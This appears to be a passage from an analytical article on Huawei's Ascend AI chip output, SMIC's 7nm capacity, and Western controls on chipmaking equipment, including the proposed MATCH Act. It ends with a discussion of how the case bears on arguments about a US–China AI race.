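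Huawei's roadmap sets a target of 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, a figure calculated by counting the transistors in every layer and dividing by the area of the package. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to an AMD accelerator due in 2026 and got 460 million. Stacking can make better chips out of an old process, but it doesn't improve the process. Each phone now needs two advanced dies, so Huawei is using more wafers to get more performance when it is already short of them.

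### Who made the Ascend chips?

Huawei's AI chips use the same class of process, but many of the dies inside them came from TSMC. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, in violation of US export controls, and that Huawei now has all of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the number at 2.9 million. TechInsights found TSMC dies and Samsung memory when it took apart the Ascend 910C, according to Notebookcheck.

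The stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered Huawei's 2024 and 2025 Ascend shipments without any dies from SMIC. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis' estimates of 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and 805,000 projected for 2025. If every 2024 chip was a single-die 910B, every 2025 chip was a two-die 910C, and, as CSIS's sources say, a quarter of the 910Cs failed in assembly, Huawei would have needed about 2.65 million dies.

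SMIC did make some of them, since CSIS's sources could describe how many good dies it got per wafer. But nobody outside the companies knows the split, so shipment totals for those years are almost useless for estimating SMIC's output. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to last about nine more months, so Ascends made since mid-2026 should be better evidence of Chinese manufacturing.

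Estimates of yearly production also vary widely. McGuire collected several and added two scenarios of his own in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | |
| Sources familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis, via The Decoder | 805,000 | |
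| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Notebookcheck, 910C only | | about 1 million |

The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. The Commerce Department's figure covers chips that China would make, while the SemiAnalysis projection includes chips with TSMC dies. A later figure supports the higher estimates. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes" are in use. If each has the standard 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, and Huawei has sold others outside these systems.

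### Huawei against Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and has TSMC make them. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps by total processing performance, the measure of calculating speed in US export rules. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. He then multiplied performance by production and found that, in his high scenario, Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the middle scenario it would produce less than 3% as much in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

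McGuire was arguing against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, so he had a reason to stress the gap. But his result doesn't depend on low estimates, since his high scenario doubled the highest public ones. Epoch AI reached a similar figure in late 2026, putting Huawei's output for the year below 4% of Nvidia's. It rates Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, at about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

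McGuire noted that the Ascend 950 would be less powerful on paper than the 910C, and suggested that Huawei might be struggling to make good chips at home. This inference is weaker than his others, because Huawei is short of wafers and may have accepted slightly lower performance per chip to get more chips from each wafer. The 950 uses smaller dies. At the defect density that gives the 910B its 20% yield, about 54 of the 143 dies on a 950 wafer would work, enough for 27 chips before assembly losses. That is more than three times the eight 910Cs Huawei would get from a wafer.

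Huawei has since moved up the release of its next chips. The training version of the Ascend 960, with roughly twice the performance of its predecessor, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы (*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). If it arrives on time, the gap in 2027 will be somewhat smaller than McGuire expected, though Epoch AI still puts the on-paper gap at about 17.5 times.

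Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia's market share in China, according to Huawei's own data. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that he gave no percentage and didn't explain the method. It also reports that permitted H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Huawei may well lead the Chinese market, but Nvidia is mostly absent from it. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for the hardest work. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models, but according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), labs like DeepSeek still train mainly on Nvidia chips.

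### Short of wafers or short of memory?

Xu also said Huawei could not meet domestic demand. An AI chip needs processor dies from a foundry like SMIC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. News of the plan had leaked in August, and CSIS's sources say Huawei used the time to stockpile more than a year's supply, mostly from Samsung.

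In 2025 memory limited Huawei's AI chip output more than the supply of processor dies did. Patel and colleagues said so in the title of their September analysis, and McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This was partly because TSMC's dies had given Huawei plenty of processors.

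The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI still calls HBM the key bottleneck and doubts that Chinese memory makers can expand fast enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. Prices fit this view. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that quotes for the Ascend 950DT rose 20–50% within two months, mainly because HBM had become more expensive. However, the Ascend 950 is the first Huawei AI chip with memory that the company designed itself, though Huawei has said little about how much of this memory it can make.

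Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, blamed processor manufacturing. "Advanced semiconductor capacity remains very limited in China," he told reporters before the Mate 90 launch, adding that Ascend chips draw on the same capacity as phones. Phone processors don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so if they are scarce too, a shortage of HBM for AI chips can't be the whole explanation. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than design skill.

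This is hard to reconcile with outside estimates of SMIC's capacity. CSIS's sources said that SMIC aimed for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected nearly as much advanced capacity. At six finished 910Cs per wafer, a million of them a year would take about 14,000 wafers a month. Thirty million phones a year would take another 7,000, or perhaps twice that with stacked dies. Together, they would still leave SMIC with a lot of spare capacity. Either SMIC missed the target, yields are worse than reported, or other customers and Huawei's own server and network chips take up much of the capacity, but public figures don't show which.

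Most likely, HBM supply still limits Ascend production, while a shortage of 7nm wafers holds back phones and smaller AI chip designers. More HBM alone would probably not help Huawei for long, because the company would soon need wafers that others are already competing for.

### Beyond SMIC

More of those wafers may come from other factories. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry group, on government orders. They say Alibaba's chip unit and the AI chip designer Cambricon could benefit. Huawei is also building factories, and The Decoder reported a 2025 forecast that these could match or exceed SMIC's capacity in 2026. Huawei's continuing shortage suggests that they have not yet done so.

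A licence gives Hua Hong the manufacturing process and saves it years of development. It still has to buy and install the machines and then find the causes of defects on its own production line, which is slow even with SMIC's help. Extra factories also add little output if they compete with SMIC for the same scarce equipment.

Neither company's management expects the shortage to end soon. According to Ma, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028. Xu thinks global supply and demand for AI chips will balance in about 2029, and 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) reports that he thinks China may take longer.

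## What the case shows about equipment controls

The mining chip came before the main American controls on chipmaking equipment, so only SMIC's later chips can help show whether those controls work. Each of those chips is evidence only about rules that came early enough to affect it.

### The rules after the mining chip

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying equipment, parts or maintenance to Chinese factories that they knew were making logic chips at 16nm or below. It also barred American citizens from helping such factories. According to Gregory Allen's 2023 CSIS paper, *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, officials hoped that a lack of parts and service would force Chinese chipmakers to close their advanced lines or convert them to older processes, rather than just keep SMIC from advancing.

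These rules had little direct effect on DUV lithography, because ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands. Restrictions on those machines came later and in stages.

| Date | Rule | Effect on DUV sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | American ban on supplying advanced Chinese factories | Little direct effect on ASML |
| July 2023 | Japanese licence requirement for advanced equipment | Nikon needs a licence for its advanced immersion scanners |
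| September 2023 | Dutch licence requirement | ASML needs a licence for its newer immersion models, but can deliver on existing licences until 1 January 2024 |
| October 2023 | American rules extended to more foreign-made scanners | ASML can no longer freely sell its older 1970i and 1980i models to advanced factories |
| December 2024 | More equipment types and 140 more organisations restricted | Little direct change, because the rules exempt equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan |

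ASML can still sell the older immersion models, with a licence, to Chinese factories that make less advanced chips. The American government has not substantially updated its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

The Kirin 9000S went on sale on 29 August 2023, about a month after the Japanese rules took effect and before the Dutch ones did. It is therefore evidence almost entirely about the American rules of October 2022. SMIC had been working on its N+2 process since early 2020 or earlier, so much of the development was finished before the American rules existed. The chip does show that those rules did not force SMIC back to older processes within their first year.

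The Kirin 9030, released in November 2025, is the first of these chips to appear with every rule in the table in force, but SMIC could have made it with scanners it bought legally before 2024. Huawei's earlier Ascend chips are poor evidence of whether the equipment controls work, because TSMC made so many of the dies.

### Machines SMIC already had

Export controls mainly stop future purchases, and SMIC had already bought a great deal of equipment. Most of its 14nm equipment could also make 7nm chips, and industry sources told CSIS that the reusable share is sometimes above 90%. SMIC was selling 14nm chips in 2019, and after that it mostly lacked skill with the machines.

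SMIC also kept buying equipment. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. These figures cover all Chinese chipmakers and leave out spare parts. Equipment suppliers called such orders "non-market demand" because the customers were buying for strategic reasons.

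Some purchases may have been illegal. Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of buying machines for its 28nm lines, which the rules allowed, and then using them at 7nm. The same etching and coating machines can do both jobs, so suppliers have trouble checking how they are used. One of CSIS's sources called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false and blamed third parties for the diversion of parts. Nobody has published proof, and SMIC had enough legal sources of equipment that it could have made the Kirin 9000S without smuggling.

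### Failure, success or something in between

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2023 that the controls had failed. They had heard that SMIC had well over 30 of ASML's advanced immersion scanners, and they said it could legally import more of the 1980i series. They calculated that 30,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield would provide more than 10 million dies a year the size of the one in Nvidia's H100. They also expected SMIC to produce a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026, with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre.

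SMIC's next process arrived in 2025, but it reached only 113 million transistors per square millimetre. Even the highest estimate of Huawei's AI chip output that year was 805,000, including many TSMC dies. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 10 million figure was the factory's calculated capacity and SMIC also had phone chips to make. More importantly, Patel and colleagues made their 5nm forecast on the condition that "nothing changes with current restrictions". Five weeks later the American government restricted sales of the 1980i to advanced factories, much as Patel and colleagues had recommended. The shortfall may therefore be evidence that tighter controls worked.

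McGuire's figures offer the best numerical support for the view that controls are working. They show Huawei far behind Nvidia in total computing power and losing ground. This is strong evidence that China has not caught up, but weaker evidence that the equipment controls are working. Huawei also lost access to TSMC and was short of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's rapid growth would have widened the gap even if SMIC had been free to buy any equipment.

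Allen thinks the Mate 60 Pro showed that the controls were not achieving all their aims, but he disagrees that this makes them useless. In his view, the Dutch and Japanese rules came too late to have their full effect. His clearest example of controls that hurt is the memory maker YMTC, which abandoned plans for a 232-layer chip after the American restrictions of late 2022. YMTC later became confident enough to restart advanced production, helped by subsidies, equipment it already owned, Dutch and Japanese machines, and better Chinese ones.

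The YMTC case fits the idea that controls disrupt a company without stopping it. But that idea is hard to prove wrong, because a delay of six months would fit it as well as a delay of ten years, and the two would justify very different policies.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objected in October 2026 that the proposed American law on DUV machines would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Global Times. Some history supports him. Douglas Fuller estimated that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. By 2021, YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American suppliers, a campaign it began after the United States acted against ZTE and Huawei.

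ASML has an interest in this argument, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. The Chinese government also set up its chip investment fund in 2014, before any of these controls. Fuller's figures mostly concern equipment for older chips, and experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced machine a 7nm factory needs. Those toolmakers have improved since, and ChinaTalk now rates their etching and deposition tools, but not their lithography machines, at or near the level advanced chips require.

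### Slowed by what?

A teardown can disprove the claim that 7nm-class chips require EUV, although TSMC had already made them without it by 2018. It can't show how many chips SMIC made, what they cost, or how much the controls delayed SMIC. Measuring the delay requires an estimate of what SMIC would have done without the controls.

One way to make the estimate is to compare SMIC with its rivals. SMIC reached 7nm from its previous generation faster than TSMC or Samsung had, so this comparison shows no sign of a slowdown. But SMIC was following a proven route, whereas Samsung's first 7nm process used EUV, which nobody had yet put into mass production.

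After 7nm, SMIC became the slower of the two companies. TSMC raised its transistor density by roughly half when it moved from 7nm in 2018 to 5nm in 2020, while SMIC's density rose by only about a quarter between 2021 and late 2025. SMIC fell behind at the point where TSMC relied on EUV. CSIS noted in 2023 that no major chipmaker had mass-produced 5nm chips without EUV.

This suggests that the 2019 EUV refusal has delayed SMIC more than the later rules have. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC was already planning to develop an EUV process with European laboratories, including Belgium's IMEC, so without the refusal it would probably have had several years of practice with EUV by now. But Intel struggled for years at a similar stage even though it could buy every machine it wanted, so SMIC might have slowed down anyway.

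In early 2020, SMIC expected its first advanced factory to reach 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2022. One source told CSIS in 2023 that SMIC's two advanced factories had reached that figure together, with about a third of the capacity at 7nm. That would leave roughly 23,000 wafers at 14nm, well short of the plan. CSIS thought SMIC had probably met the target, though, and even a real shortfall could have come from weak demand, since the chip market was oversupplied at the time.

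Other factors helped SMIC advance. The Chinese state has given the chip industry more than $100 billion, and SMIC hired engineers from Taiwan and received a lot of foreign technical advice. American policy also gave it Huawei as a customer. In 2018 only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7nm processors, and TSMC made both companies' chips. If the United States had not cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei would have had little reason to pay more for SMIC's inferior process, and SMIC would have had far fewer orders to learn from.

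The controls on Huawei therefore probably sped up SMIC's 7nm production, while the controls on equipment slowed its progress beyond 7nm. The evidence supports a delay beyond 7nm, and the lack of EUV is the most likely main cause. The evidence is much weaker on how much the rules since 2022 have reduced the number of 7nm chips produced.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both chambers of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The bill would write existing equipment controls into law and press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equally strict ones. It targets immersion DUV scanners and support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), so it would affect the machines SMIC already has. If allies did not comply within 150 days, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies,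 on the grounds that their machines depend on American technology.

Servicing matters most to the bill's supporters. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are. ChinaTalk reports that both keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without those workers. Supporters also think it unfair that foreign companies earn money from work that American ones had to give up.

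The same article gives reasons for doubt. Most of the engineers who maintain these machines are Chinese and were hired in China, so they would still be there if ASML left. Parts would be a bigger problem. Immersion scanners need new lasers from time to time, and the bill leaves unclear whether ASML's Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton could still deliver them. RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply them instead. But if the scanners did fail, advanced Chinese chipmaking could end for some years, according to ChinaTalk, because China has no good substitute for them.

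The Dutch government is fighting the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that it goes "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, as Quell reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). He also plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026).

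Congress had not passed the MATCH Act as of 4 December 2026, but the bill's chances had improved. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that the MATCH Act is one of them and that its backers needed only Scott's approval to attach it. Attaching it would help because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

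Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the servicing provision. Earlier drafts banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new version would require it to get American permission. The provision's effect would depend on how often officials granted it. In the months after SMIC's Entity Listing, they refused fewer than 1% of licence applications. If officials refused permission, SMIC's output over the following year would show fairly directly how much it depends on foreign engineers and parts.

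### The case in arguments about AI races

Writers on competition between American and Chinese AI developers have drawn opposite lessons from SMIC's progress. Patel and colleagues used the Kirin 9000S to argue that China would soon make its own AI chips in large quantities. They also expected several Chinese companies to be able to train models better than GPT-4 in 2024, mainly using imported Nvidia chips. McGuire used Huawei's low output to argue against H200 sales to China.

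In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that SMIC's 7nm process is good enough for a serious Chinese AI effort, since Nvidia's A100 was a 7nm chip, and that the open question was how many chips SMIC could make. Later output estimates suggest that he was right to worry about quantity.

A delay of a few years matters most to people who expect powerful AI soon. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If export controls kept China from getting that many chips, he wrote, the United States and its allies might take a lead, and even a temporary lead could become lasting because AI can help build better AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he also has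 a commercial interest in the controls.

If Epoch AI is right about how long Huawei will trail Nvidia, the lag would cover the whole period that Amodei had in mind. If the decisive advances come in the late 2030s instead, a delay of a few years matters less, and Chinese toolmakers would have another decade to learn to build immersion scanners, which makes Dassen's warning about them more important.
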